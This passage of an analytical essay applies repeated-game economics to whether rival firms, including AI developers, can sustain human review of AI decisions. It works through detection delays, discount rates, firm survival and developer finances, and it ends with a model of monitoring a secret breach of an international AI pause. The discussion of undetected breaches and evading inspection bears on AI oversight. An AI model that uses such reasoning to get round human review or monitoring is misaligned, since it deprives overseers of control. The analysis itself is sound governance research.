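Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not calculate how patient firms would have to be for restraint to hold in their layoff model, but a threshold follows from their payoffs. Suppose all N firms follow the grim trigger, so that one firm's automation leads all the others to automate. In the frictionless version, T − R is L(s − ℓ/N) and T − P is Lℓ(1 − 1/N), where L is the number of tasks per firm, s is the saving per task and ℓ is the demand that each automated task destroys. Dividing the first by the second gives

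δ* = (sN − ℓ)/(ℓ(N − 1)).

The table gives the threshold for different numbers of firms and different ratios of saving to lost demand.

| Number of firms | s = 0.55ℓ | s = 0.75ℓ | s = 0.9ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Very many | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Adding competitors raises the threshold, but never above s/ℓ, and most of the increase comes from the first few added. When s is 0.75ℓ, going from two firms to ten raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.72, and going from ten to a thousand adds less than 0.03. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold as the grim trigger here because T + S equals R + P.

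When each further task is harder to automate than the last, the threshold does not depend on the number of firms, as long as both automation rates lie between 0 and 100 percent. In the earlier seven-firm illustration, where restraint means automating 35 percent of tasks instead of 65, the threshold is (10.6 − 6.1)/(10.6 − 1.6), or 0.5. It is one half because a lone breach gains kLΔ²/2, where k is the integration cost and Δ is the gap between the two rates, and retaliation by everyone then lowers the breacher's payoff by twice that, kLΔ².

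A looser limit requires less patience. If the seven firms agreed to stop at 50 percent instead of 35, they would give up half as much automation, and the threshold would fall to 0.25. A firm gains little by moving from 50 to 65 percent, because automating the last tasks barely covers its cost.

These thresholds assume that every firm sees a breach at once and responds in the next round, which is less likely when there are many firms.

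### From rounds to calendar time

A discount factor per round is hard to interpret without knowing how long a round lasts, so it is easier to work with two quantities measured in calendar time. The effective discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future payoffs lose value. It adds together impatience, the risk of leaving the market and the chance that the competition ends. The detection delay, L, which no longer stands for the number of tasks, is the time in years between a breach and the rivals' response. A payoff that arrives L years from now is worth e^(−ρL) of its face value today.

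Let T, R and P now be yearly earnings. Steady restraint is worth R/ρ. A firm that breaches earns at the rate T until its rivals respond and at the rate P afterwards, which is worth

[T(1 − e^(−ρL)) + P·e^(−ρL)]/ρ.

Restraint is at least as good when

e^(−ρL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the grim-trigger condition with the detection delay as the length of a round. Taking logarithms gives the longest delay that restraint can survive:

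L ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]/ρ.

For the two firms, the ratio in brackets is 2, so L can be at most ln 2/ρ, or about 0.69/ρ. The table compares this with a market whose threshold is 0.75, such as the layoff model with very many firms and s equal to 0.75ℓ.

| ρ per year | Value today of a dollar due in one year | Longest delay, threshold 0.5 | Longest delay, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 cents | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
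| 0.5 | 61 cents | 1.4 years | 7 months |
| 1 | 37 cents | 8 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 14 cents | 4 months | 1.7 months |

Firms with a long and secure future can sustain restraint even when detection is slow. With a ρ of 0.1, the two firms could do so even if a breach stayed hidden for six years, but with a ρ of 2, each would have to notice and respond to the other's breach within four months.

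The delay L includes all the time before retaliation starts to hurt A. Suppose A drops its review in January and wins customers from B on price and speed when contracts come up for renewal the following January. B spends two months finding out why it lost them and another three removing its own reviewers. L is then 17 months, and restraint pays only if ρ is below about 0.49. If A instead announces mass layoffs, as Block did, B can start removing its reviewers immediately, which cuts L to three months, and restraint pays at any ρ up to about 2.8.

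Working backwards like this is useful when an analyst can estimate the delay more easily than the firms' patience. It also shows that halving the delay lets the firms sustain restraint with twice the discount rate. Speeding up detection may be much easier than making a company's owners more patient.

The formula assumes that the gain from a breach starts at once and ends when rivals respond, an assumption that needs checking. If customers take a year to switch, a rival that responds within six months prevents most of the gain, and restraint is easier to sustain than the formula implies. If customers stay with the breaching firm after its rivals retaliate, P is higher for that firm than for the others, and restraint is harder to sustain.

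### When rivals cannot be sure

B could respond faster by retaliating at the first suspicion, but then it would sometimes punish a firm that had done nothing. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit output. Members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which may be low because somebody cheated or because demand is weak.

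The members can still police themselves by agreeing on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they keep limiting output. If the price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then start again. If the agreement works, nobody cheats, so every such period is caused by weak demand. The members know this, but they still have to carry out the punishment, because if they excused low prices whenever demand might be to blame, each member could cheat and blame demand. Garrido-Merchán describes the resulting problem as weighing the deterrent effect of punishment against its cost when everyone is cooperating.

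A similar rule for the two firms shows how large this cost can be. Suppose some signal raises an alarm in a quarter with probability q if neither firm has breached, and with a higher probability h if one of them has. After an alarm, both firms drop their review for K quarters and then restore it. Let X be δ + δ² + … + δ^K, the weight today of those K quarters, and let v be each firm's average payoff per quarter while the rule is in force, with later quarters counting for less. An alarm replaces K quarters worth v with K quarters worth P, so it costs each firm X(v − P). Since alarms also occur when nobody has breached, v is below R:

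v = R − qX(v − P), which gives v = P + (R − P)/(1 + qX).

A breach gains T − R and raises the probability of an alarm by h − q. It does not pay when

T − R ≤ (h − q)X(v − P).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the alarm goes off in 10 percent of innocent quarters and 70 percent of quarters with a breach. Deterring a breach then takes at least three quarters of retaliation. With three, false alarms lower the average payoff from 10 to 8.8 even though neither firm ever breaches, and in the long run the firms spend almost a quarter of their time without human review. Restraint also requires more patience. With perfect observation, a δ of 0.5 is enough, but with this alarm the firms need 0.67 even if retaliation is permanent, and 0.81 if it lasts three quarters.

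No amount of patience is enough if the alarm is too unreliable. Restraint is possible under such a rule only if h/q exceeds (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 for the two firms. An alarm only one and a half times as likely after a breach as without one therefore cannot sustain restraint between them.

Firms do better with an alarm that seldom goes off but is usually right. Suppose they raise the standard of evidence so that the alarm goes off in 2 percent of quarters without a breach and only 30 percent of quarters with one. Retaliation then has to last six quarters instead of three, because most breaches go unnoticed in the quarter they happen. But false alarms are so much rarer that the average payoff rises from 8.8 to 9.5.

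### What rivals can see of delegation inside a firm

Rivals in a cartel at least share a market price. Delegation happens inside a firm, so its rivals usually see only the consequences, such as faster service, lower prices, more complaints or fewer job advertisements, all of which also have innocent causes.

Suppose B judges A by the time A takes to settle a claim. With human review, A's quarterly average is normally distributed around a mean of six days, with a standard deviation of one day. Without review, the mean would be four days. B treats an average below 4.5 days as a sign that A has dropped review. The average falls that low in about 7 percent of quarters if A keeps its review and in 69 percent if A drops it entirely. With δ at 0.9, retaliation lasting three quarters deters A from dropping its review, and the average payoff is 9.2.

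A might instead stop reviewing one claim in ten. Suppose this brings a tenth of the gain, 0.6 a quarter, and shortens the average settlement time by 0.2 days. The probability of an alarm rises only from about 7 percent to 10 percent. Retaliation lasting three quarters then costs A an expected 0.4, less than the 0.6 it gains, so the small breach is profitable even though the large one is not. Deterring it takes seven quarters of retaliation, and because each false alarm now triggers this longer retaliation, the average payoff falls to 8.6. Firms that watch one another through signals like settlement time may find it more profitable to tolerate small breaches than to deter them. But if each firm makes small breaches that its rivals tolerate, human review can gradually shrink.

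A breach is harder to detect from profits when there are more firms. In the ten-firm layoff example, a firm that automates costs each rival $3 million a year. Suppose ordinary variation in a rival's yearly profit has a standard deviation of $6 million. If rivals could observe only their own profits, permanent retaliation would deter a breach only if firms valued next year's dollar at more than 99.5 cents, whatever level of loss triggered the retaliation. With perfect observation, 63 cents would be enough. With a hundred such firms, each rival would lose only $0.3 million, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

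Pooling information would make restraint much easier to sustain. If the nine rivals combined their accounts and the ordinary ups and downs in their profits were unrelated, a dollar next year would need to be worth only about 84 cents today. But the profits of firms in one market usually rise and fall together, so the real improvement would be smaller.

An outside body can see more of a firm's automation than its rivals can. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a tax authority could measure automation approximately through mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy, and that AI adoption increasingly leaves purchasing records. They use this to support a tax, but the same records would also shorten the detection delay and reduce false alarms if rivals could see them.

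Occasional evidence can be enough if it is reliable. An employee who leaves for a rival, or a memo that reaches the press, may reveal that a firm has stopped reviewing its AI's decisions. Such evidence is infrequent, but it rarely implicates an innocent firm. If q is close to zero and δ is 0.9, permanent retaliation deters the two firms from breaching as long as a breach has at least an 11 percent chance of being detected each quarter. If δ is 0.8, the chance must be at least 25 percent.

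## Estimating how much firms value the future

The longest detection delay that restraint can survive depends on ρ, the effective discount rate, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst can build an estimate from three parts:

ρ = r + h + m.

Here r is the yearly return the firm requires on its money. The exit hazard, h, is the chance per year that the firm disappears, given that it has survived so far. The third part, m, is the chance per year that the managers who decide about delegation leave, given that they have stayed so far. They may leave before the consequences arrive. The chance that the whole competition ends would be a fourth part and needs separate treatment.

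The three parts can be added together only if they are all continuous yearly rates. A required return of 11.5 percent a year becomes ln(1.115), or 0.109. A firm with a 20 percent chance of closing within a year has a closure rate h of −ln(0.8), or 0.22.

### The return that firms require

Restraint resembles an investment because the firm gives up profit now to earn more later. Firms judge investments against a hurdle rate, the lowest return they will accept, so the hurdle rate is a reasonable estimate of r. This works only if managers weigh a decision about human review as they would a new plant, which may not be true.

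For *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), Gormsen and Huber searched transcripts of listed firms' calls with investors. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from 2002 to 2021 and recorded a rate only when managers stated it explicitly. The software company Intuit, for example, said in 2014 that its cost of capital was 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate was 15 percent. Across 1,284 firms, the average hurdle rate was 15.7 percent, and most firms' rates were between 8 and 27.5 percent.

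That average overstates how impatient firms are. Many firms leave headquarters and other overhead costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. The average was 11.5 percent where Gormsen and Huber were certain that the forecast included all overhead. Firms' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4 percent. An analyst could use 11.5 percent as a central estimate, with 8.4 percent and the higher average as the range. All the rates include inflation, so an analyst who states the payoffs in constant prices should subtract inflation.

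Firms with market power tend to keep their hurdle rates steady when capital gets cheaper, because competition does not force the rates down. These firms may therefore be less patient than their financing would allow. They often have few rivals, which would otherwise make restraint easiest to sustain.

Start-ups need more care, because the data cover mostly large listed firms. Investors often demand very high returns from start-ups to make up for the many that fail, so adding an exit hazard h to such a return would count failure twice. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) argues that investors in small drug companies that depend on a single program can spread that risk over many companies, which suggests a discount rate closer to the risk-free rate. The risk of failure then belongs in h alone.

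### The chance that a firm disappears

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as dead once it stopped reporting sales. The hazard, or rate at which surviving companies died, was roughly constant at every age, and about half of the companies disappeared within a decade. Assuming a constant hazard and allowing for companies still alive in 2009, they estimated it at 0.058 a year. Curves fitted without assuming a constant hazard gave about 0.07, or 0.09 for the years since 1975, but implied that some companies never disappear.

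Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of these deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. An acquired firm's owners usually receive a price that reflects its expected profits, so they still lose if a breach has reduced those profits. If we count only bankruptcy and liquidation, h would be about 0.005. The true figure for owners probably lies between 0.005 and 0.058, because Daepp and colleagues could not assign a specific cause to 28 percent of the deaths.

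Very large firms last longer. *On the Mortality of Companies* found that 53 of the 100 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index in 1984 were no longer in it in 2021, counting takeovers and mergers as deaths. That is an average loss of about 2 percent a year.

Research disagrees about young firms. Daepp and colleagues cite evidence that new businesses die more often, but also a German study in which their starting capital protected them at first. The second pattern suggests estimating a start-up's hazard from its cash. If it has money for τ years and then a probability p of raising more, its average hazard is

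h = −ln(p)/τ.

A start-up with cash for one year and even odds of raising more has an h of 0.69.

### Managers who leave first

Suppose a manager expects to stay about five years, so m is 0.2, and doesn't care what happens after they leave. Then ρ rises from 0.109 to 0.309, even if the firm is certain to survive. With a critical discount factor of 0.5, as for the two claims-handling firms, the longest tolerable delay falls from 6.4 years to 2.2.

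Shares can undo much of this. If half of the manager's stake is in shares they keep after leaving, later retaliation still costs them money, and the longest delay rises to 4.8 years. An annual bonus has the opposite effect, because it can reward a breach before rivals notice it.

Founders who control their company may have a very low m. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely, through a special class of share. A long tenure lengthens founders' horizon but does not make them value later profits more than other owners do.

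### How long AI developers' money will last

OpenAI depends heavily on new funding. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. In December 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) relayed press reports that it expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than planned, and $40 billion in 2027. A July presentation to investors had projected negative cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, or about $56 billion a year. OpenAI was also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, and it had no credit rating from the major agencies, which made borrowing expensive.

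Yet OpenAI was not close to failure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) put its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. That would cover its expected cash burn through 2027 and, at $56 billion a year, run out during 2028. These figures come from leaks rather than published accounts. OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple in 2027.

Anthropic's finances look quite different. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October, and its stock market listing in November raised more than another $100 billion.

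But Anthropic has also committed to $518 billion of computing purchases that it largely cannot cancel, according to a draft prospectus described in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. If a rival took its customers, Anthropic could not cut its costs to match the lost revenue. Its exit hazard therefore depends more on keeping up with rivals than one would guess from its cash balance.

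### Would expected AI raise interest rates?

People who expect AI to transform the economy may value later money less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, because an extra dollar later is worth less to them, or if they think AI might kill everyone. Lenders would demand higher rates in both cases. In a post that preceded the paper, they observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

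Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth can take different forms, so its link to interest rates is less simple. For example, people who expect new and better things to buy later may save more, which would push rates down. It is also doubtful that people behave as the extinction half of the argument assumes, since someone who borrows heavily because the world may end has to repay the money if it doesn't.

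Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, also derives high interest rates, but through a different mechanism. In this model, households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of the AI labor that replaces workers, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. But households also accept lower returns on productive capital because of the advantage that wealth will bring, so firms' cost of capital might rise much less than interest rates.

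Even a large rise in interest rates would affect firms' decisions slowly. Gormsen and Huber found that a one-point increase in a firm's perceived cost of capital raised its hurdle rate by only a quarter of a point over three to four years. If the full ten-point rise did pass through, a firm with a ρ of 0.17 would move to about 0.27, and its longest delay would fall from 4.2 years to 2.6. An analyst who adds the risk of a shared disaster separately should exclude any part of the interest rate that already reflects it.

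### A profitable incumbent and a loss-making start-up

The incumbent in the table requires a return of 11.5 percent and has an exit hazard of 0.058, which Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies. In one version it acts for its owners, and in the other it is run by managers who expect to stay five years and keep no shares.

The first start-up has enough cash for two years, roughly OpenAI's position if it raised nothing more, and an assumed 50% chance of raising money after that. That chance is pessimistic for a company of OpenAI's size, which could cut spending, sell shares at a lower price or find a buyer. The second start-up has enough cash for one year and the same chance of raising more. The founders of both intend to stay, so m is zero.

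| Firm | r | h | m | ρ | Longest delay, threshold 0.5 | Longest delay, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent run for its owners | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.17 | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Incumbent run by short-term managers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 9 months |
| Start-up with two years' cash | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| Start-up with one year's cash | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.80 | 10 months | 4 months |

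The odds of raising money matter most for the start-ups. If the start-up with two years' cash had a 90 percent chance of raising money instead of a 50 percent chance, its h would be 0.05 and it would be about as patient as the incumbent. Treating the risk as constant, when it really arrives every two years, gives a longest delay of 1.5 years, compared with 1.6 in the exact calculation.

A manager's short tenure can make an incumbent almost as impatient as a start-up with a 50% chance of losing its funding in two years.

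### Is uncertain survival enough to break restraint?

Running the calculation backwards gives the yearly chance of exit above which restraint fails. The next table does this for a firm that requires an 11.5 percent return and whose managers stay.

| Detection delay | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 93 percent | 65 percent |
| 17 months | 32 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 years | 21 percent | 3 percent |

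If rivals respond within three months, as they might after publicly announced layoffs, uncertain survival would break restraint only if a firm were almost certain to disappear within the year. If they take 17 months, as in the earlier example of contracts renewed once a year, a start-up with one year's cash would breach but most listed firms would not. With the higher threshold, a chance of exit not far above that of an ordinary listed company is enough to make a firm breach. Uncertain survival therefore breaks restraint mainly when breaches are also hard to see or very tempting.

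In a market of two firms, A and B, each firm's ρ should also include the other's exit hazard. If B disappears, it can no longer punish A, so A earns the same from then on whether or not it breached. When the incumbent faces the start-up with two years' cash, both have a ρ of 0.51 and a longest delay of 16 months, just short of the 17 months that the renewal example requires. Without the start-up's exit hazard, the incumbent's longest delay would be four years. If another firm buys the start-up and keeps competing, it can still punish the incumbent, so this correction is too large.

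### What a single rate misses

Using a single discount rate assumes that a firm's choice does not affect whether it survives. Suppose one of the claims-handling firms must repay a $12 million loan at the end of the quarter or close. It earns $10 million that quarter if it shows restraint and $16 million if it breaches. It will breach however much it values later quarters, because otherwise it can't repay the loan and will close.

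A firm near failure also has less to lose from accidents. Suppose dropping review also brings a one in ten chance of a lawsuit that costs $100 million. A healthy firm expects to lose $10 million this way, more than the $6 million it gains by breaching, so it keeps its reviewers even if its rival would never respond. If a firm's owners have only $20 million left to lose, including future profits, their expected loss is $2 million, because bankruptcy leaves the rest of the bill to creditors and the people who sued. That is less than the gain from breaching, so the owners do better to take the risk. The kind of delegation matters too, because dismissing reviewers saves cash immediately, whereas rebuilding a department around AI takes money that a failing firm may not have.

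Exit also brings in firms that have no history with the others. In a market of ten firms, each with an annual exit hazard of 0.058, one leaves about every 21 months. Its replacement has never seen the remaining firms hold back or punish a breach, so it has less reason to believe that they will. An acquirer may be in the same position, since the managers who kept to the understanding may leave with the sale.

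Finally, a breach may be profitable because it destroys the rival. Suppose that A would earn 20 a quarter if B closed, and that a breach has a probability x of forcing B out before B can respond. If B survives, it retaliates forever and A earns 4 a quarter. By breaching, A gains 6 at once, and its later earnings change from 10 a quarter to an average of 20x + 4(1 − x). If x is above 0.375, that average is above 10, so A gains both now and later. Patience then cannot sustain restraint, and a more patient A has more to gain from breaching.

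AI developers may believe that a firm that holds back will lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that this will happen to the company unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its AI systems improve their own successors. If its managers believe this, a longer horizon makes them more willing to delegate AI research, because they expect restraint to lose them the later profits that would have made restraint worthwhile.

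## Allowing for rapid capability change

So far the two claims-handling firms have faced the same four payoffs every quarter, but AI improves too quickly for that to be realistic. A better model can enlarge the whole market, make a breach more tempting for a few months, or let one firm pull so far ahead that retaliation barely hurts it. Some of these changes make restraint harder, and others make it easier.

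### Growing and fluctuating stakes

Suppose the market for claims handling grows, so that all four payoffs rise by the same percentage every year. Retaliation in later years then costs a breaching firm more, compared with what it gains today. If the payoffs grow at a continuous yearly rate g, the delay formula stays the same except that ρ − g replaces ρ:

L ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]/(ρ − g).

With a ρ of 0.5, the two firms can tolerate a detection delay of 1.4 years in a market of constant size. If the market grows 35 percent a year (g = 0.3), they can tolerate a delay of 3.5 years.

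Growth that fast does not last, and restraint becomes harder to sustain as growth ends. Suppose the payoffs double every year for three years and then stay level. At the start of the boom, the firms can tolerate a delay of 2.9 years in noticing and answering a breach, but once growth stops they can tolerate only 1.4. If they need two years, restraint is in their interest at the start of the boom but not once growth stops.

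*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* also finds that market growth helps firms collude on price if the number of firms stays the same. But growing markets tend to attract new firms, and firms that expect new competitors gain less from colluding. Growth therefore helps collusion mainly where entry is difficult.

A brief rise in the gain from a breach has the opposite effect, making restraint harder to sustain. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that a cartel is most fragile when demand is unusually high, because cheating pays most then, while the punishment comes later, when demand is back to normal. Suppose a new AI model triples the gain from a breach for one quarter, from 6 to 18, because many insurers are choosing new suppliers at once. A breach still costs 6 in each later quarter, so restraint requires a δ of at least 0.75 in that quarter, compared with 0.5 before and after.

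The order in which high and low stakes arrive also affects how high δ must be. Suppose the stakes are 50 percent above average in good quarters and 50 percent below in bad ones. If good and bad quarters come at random, the firms need a δ of 0.6. If the quarters alternate, they need 0.63, because retaliation for a breach in a good quarter starts in a bad one, when the firm that breached has less to lose. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington studied predictable cycles in 1991 and found that firms have more trouble colluding when demand is falling than when it is rising.

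When the temptation to break an agreement rises, competitors can loosen the agreement instead of abandoning it. A cartel can lower its price a little during a boom so that its members gain less by undercutting it. The claims-handling firms could agree to review only large claims in the quarter when the new model arrives, so that a firm breaking the agreement would have less review to drop. But the looser rule could become permanent, especially if new models arrive every few months.

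### A chance that one firm leaps ahead

Firms also have less to lose from retaliation if a breakthrough may soon reorder the market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* illustrates this with two firms that share a market. In each period, with probability x, one of them makes an innovation that drives the other out. Restraint matters only until the breakthrough, so the firms act as if their discount factor were δ(1 − x).

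The same correction raises the δ that the claims-handling firms need from 0.5 to 0.56 if there is a 10 percent chance of such a breakthrough each quarter. If the chance is more than 50 percent, no δ is high enough. In calendar time, the yearly rate of breakthroughs is added to ρ. The incumbent run for its owners, with a ρ of 0.17, can tolerate a delay of 4.2 years when no breakthrough is in sight. If it expects one every three years on average, its ρ rises to 0.5 and its longest tolerable delay falls to 1.4 years.

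The size of the prize does not affect this result, because the model assumes that a breach does not change a firm's chance of making the breakthrough. That assumption may fail for AI developers, since letting AI systems run experiments without review may make a developer more likely to succeed. Suppose a breach raises a firm's chance by three percentage points in the quarter before its rival responds, and making the breakthrough is worth $200 million more to the firm than not making it. The extra expected gain is $6 million, which doubles the immediate gain from the breach and raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.67. With a prize of $2 billion, the extra gain would be $60 million and the required δ about 0.92.

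### An advantage that lasts after retaliation

Smaller advantages from a breach can also last after the other firm responds. Suppose A drops human review a year before B finds out. By the time B responds, A has a year's experience of handling claims without reviewers, and some of the customers it won may not want to switch back. The grim-trigger formula leaves out these advantages because it assumes both firms earn P once they have both dropped review.

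The following calculation extends the two-firm example and is not a published result. Let a be the extra amount per year that A earns after B retaliates, so that A earns P + a instead of P. Restraint is then at least as good as a breach when

R/ρ ≥ [T(1 − e^(−ρL)) + (P + a)e^(−ρL)]/ρ,

which simplifies to

e^(−ρL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − a).

When a = 3, the right side is 6/9 instead of 6/12, so the longest tolerable delay falls from 0.69/ρ to 0.41/ρ. The table shows this drop for the incumbent that is run for its owners and for the start-up with two years' cash.

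| Lasting advantage a | A's earnings after retaliation | Longest delay | Incumbent (ρ = 0.17) | Start-up (ρ = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.69/ρ | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 5 | 0.61/ρ | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 7 | 0.41/ρ | 2.4 years | 11 months |
| 5 | 9 | 0.15/ρ | 11 months | 4 months |
| 6 or more | 10 or more | none | none | none |

When a is 6 or more, A earns at least as much after B retaliates as it did under restraint, so neither patience nor fast detection can deter the breach. Even a smaller advantage can change the result. In the earlier example, where customers renew once a year and rivals take 17 months to respond, the start-up could barely sustain restraint without a lasting advantage, but it breaches when a is 3.

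Most advantages fade as rivals learn to copy them. If A's advantage starts at a and shrinks at a yearly rate f, it is worth as much to A as a permanent advantage of

aρ/(ρ + f).

For the incumbent, an advantage of 6 that fades at a rate of 1, and so lasts about a year on average, is equivalent to a permanent advantage of only 0.9. The incumbent's longest delay is then 3.7 years, and the start-up's is 1.1 years. Patience again helps restraint, because a patient firm gives less weight to the year in which it is ahead.

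### How quickly do AI leads fade?

One way to estimate f for AI developers is to count how often the lead among models changes hands. If the best model on a broad set of tests keeps its place for six months on average, f is about 2, and an advantage of 6 is worth less to the incumbent than a permanent advantage of 0.5. The count should cover several years, since a few releases close together can make the lead look much less secure than it is.

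Changes in which developer leads on tests are an imperfect measure of changes in which developer profits most. Two developers that release models in alternate quarters may swap first place four times a year without any customer switching. An analyst should therefore also look at market shares and at how long customers stay with a developer after a rival releases a better model.

Past turnover may also be a poor guide to a lead gained through a breach. When developers use similar methods, a new model gives its maker a head start that rivals can soon match. But a developer that stops reviewing its AI's research may keep moving faster than rivals that still review theirs. Its lead would then grow until they respond, leaving it in a stronger position afterwards.

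*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this difference for a leading country and a follower. The follower learns from what the leader has already discovered, which closes part of the gap each month. In the model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to overtake a leader that stops completely, but it never overtakes one that keeps moving at least as fast as the follower's own research. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are judgments, not measurements of any country's lead.

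### When a longer future makes breach more attractive

If a breach gives a lasting advantage, more patience can make it more likely. Suppose the first of the two firms to drop its review has to spend 10 on developing the software, which the other can later buy cheaply. A would then earn 6 instead of 16 in the quarter of the breach. Suppose also that A keeps an advantage of 8 after B retaliates, so that it earns 12 a quarter from then on. Compared with restraint, A loses 4 now and gains 2 in every later quarter. This pays if

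2δ/(1 − δ) > 4,

that is, if δ is above 2/3. At a δ of 0.5 A keeps its reviewers, and at 0.9 it dismisses them, even though it knows that B will retaliate. The usual effect of patience has reversed because A is now investing in a better position.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found this reversal in a model of conflict over time. The outcome was less efficient when the rivals valued the future more and when resources could grow faster, although growth helps firms that share it evenly. Likewise, in the example, a firm with a δ of 0.6 does not breach if payoffs stay constant, but it does if they grow by 15 percent a quarter, because the later gains are then large enough to make breaching worthwhile.

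Two well-informed rivals may enter such a contest even when they could agree to share the market. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) explains why with a model in which both sides gain in the short run from settling a dispute peacefully, but whoever does better today is also likely to do better tomorrow. War offers a chance of a permanent advantage with compounding rewards, and a peaceful settlement gives up that chance, so rivals may fight even though neither has misjudged the other.

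Both papers model conflict over resources, and delegation resembles such conflict only when a breach changes who is stronger later. This effect is probably modest in claims handling, because an insurer can switch suppliers when its contract ends. It could be much larger for a developer whose AI systems help build their own successors, since a better system today would speed up work on the next one. Much therefore depends on whether rivals can catch up, and a developer's managers may disagree with outside analysts about that.

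### Delegation that firms cannot reverse

A firm that dismisses its reviewers may not be able to get them back. Experienced adjusters find other jobs, and those who remain lose the habit of reading files closely. After a few years there may be nobody left to train new adjusters. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that a firm could restore its review whenever it chose.

Irreversibility makes retaliation more credible in one respect, because A cannot persuade B to restore review a quarter later. The two firms then need a δ of only 0.5 to sustain restraint, the same as under a grim trigger.

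But irreversible delegation also makes mistakes permanent. With a δ of 0.9 and the earlier alarm, which goes off in 10 percent of quarters without a breach, the firms earned an average of 8.8 a quarter because they could restore human review after each false alarm. If retaliation cannot be reversed, the first false alarm ends review for good, after ten quarters on average, and the average discounted payoff falls to 7.2. Firms whose delegation is hard to reverse should therefore demand much stronger evidence before they respond to a suspected breach.

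*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) helps explain what happens if the firms later want their reviewers back. In its model, each of two players gains from the other's cooperation and loses from its own. They each choose a level of cooperation in every round and can never lower it, so a player can punish the other only by refusing further increases. The players therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold.

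They have to increase their cooperation step by step. In one of the paper's examples, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, so both would do best at a level of 1. With a δ of 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, approaching 0.8 without reaching it. The limit equals δ in this example, so more patient players get closer to 1. In a version with linear payoffs, sufficiently patient players approach full cooperation, while less patient ones never cooperate.

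Their model makes cooperation irreversible, whereas in delegation it is usually the breach that cannot be undone. The model applies most closely when firms try to rebuild human review after both have dropped it. Training a new department of adjusters is costly, and a firm cannot recover that money if its rival fails to do the same. Each firm would want to hire a few people first and see whether the other followed. Lockwood and Thomas expect similar gradualism in disarmament, because destroyed weapons are hard to replace. Two firms that dismissed their reviewers in a month might therefore take years to rebuild the departments by mutual agreement, and might stop short of their original staffing levels.

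### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

Capability change can undermine restraint even when nobody gets ahead. Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to stop improving their most advanced AI. Such a pause is stricter than requiring human review, but the problem is similar, because each side must be able to respond before the other gains from a secret breach.

In Gan's model, both countries continue safety research during the pause but stop capability research, so the capability gap between them stays the same. However, both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research at a given capability, so that speed doubles every year. A secret program that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap in less time.

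Gan treats the follower's catch-up time as the leader's response window, the time the leader has to discover the follower's program and restart its own. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year, and 5.74 months after two.

The countries can pay for monitoring, which makes a discovery more likely within the window. Suppose inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m per month if one side is cheating. Within a window of w months, they catch it with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that escapes detection earns T. If the inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts its research and both earn P. Cheating does not pay when

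e^(−mw)(T − P) ≤ R − P, or m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

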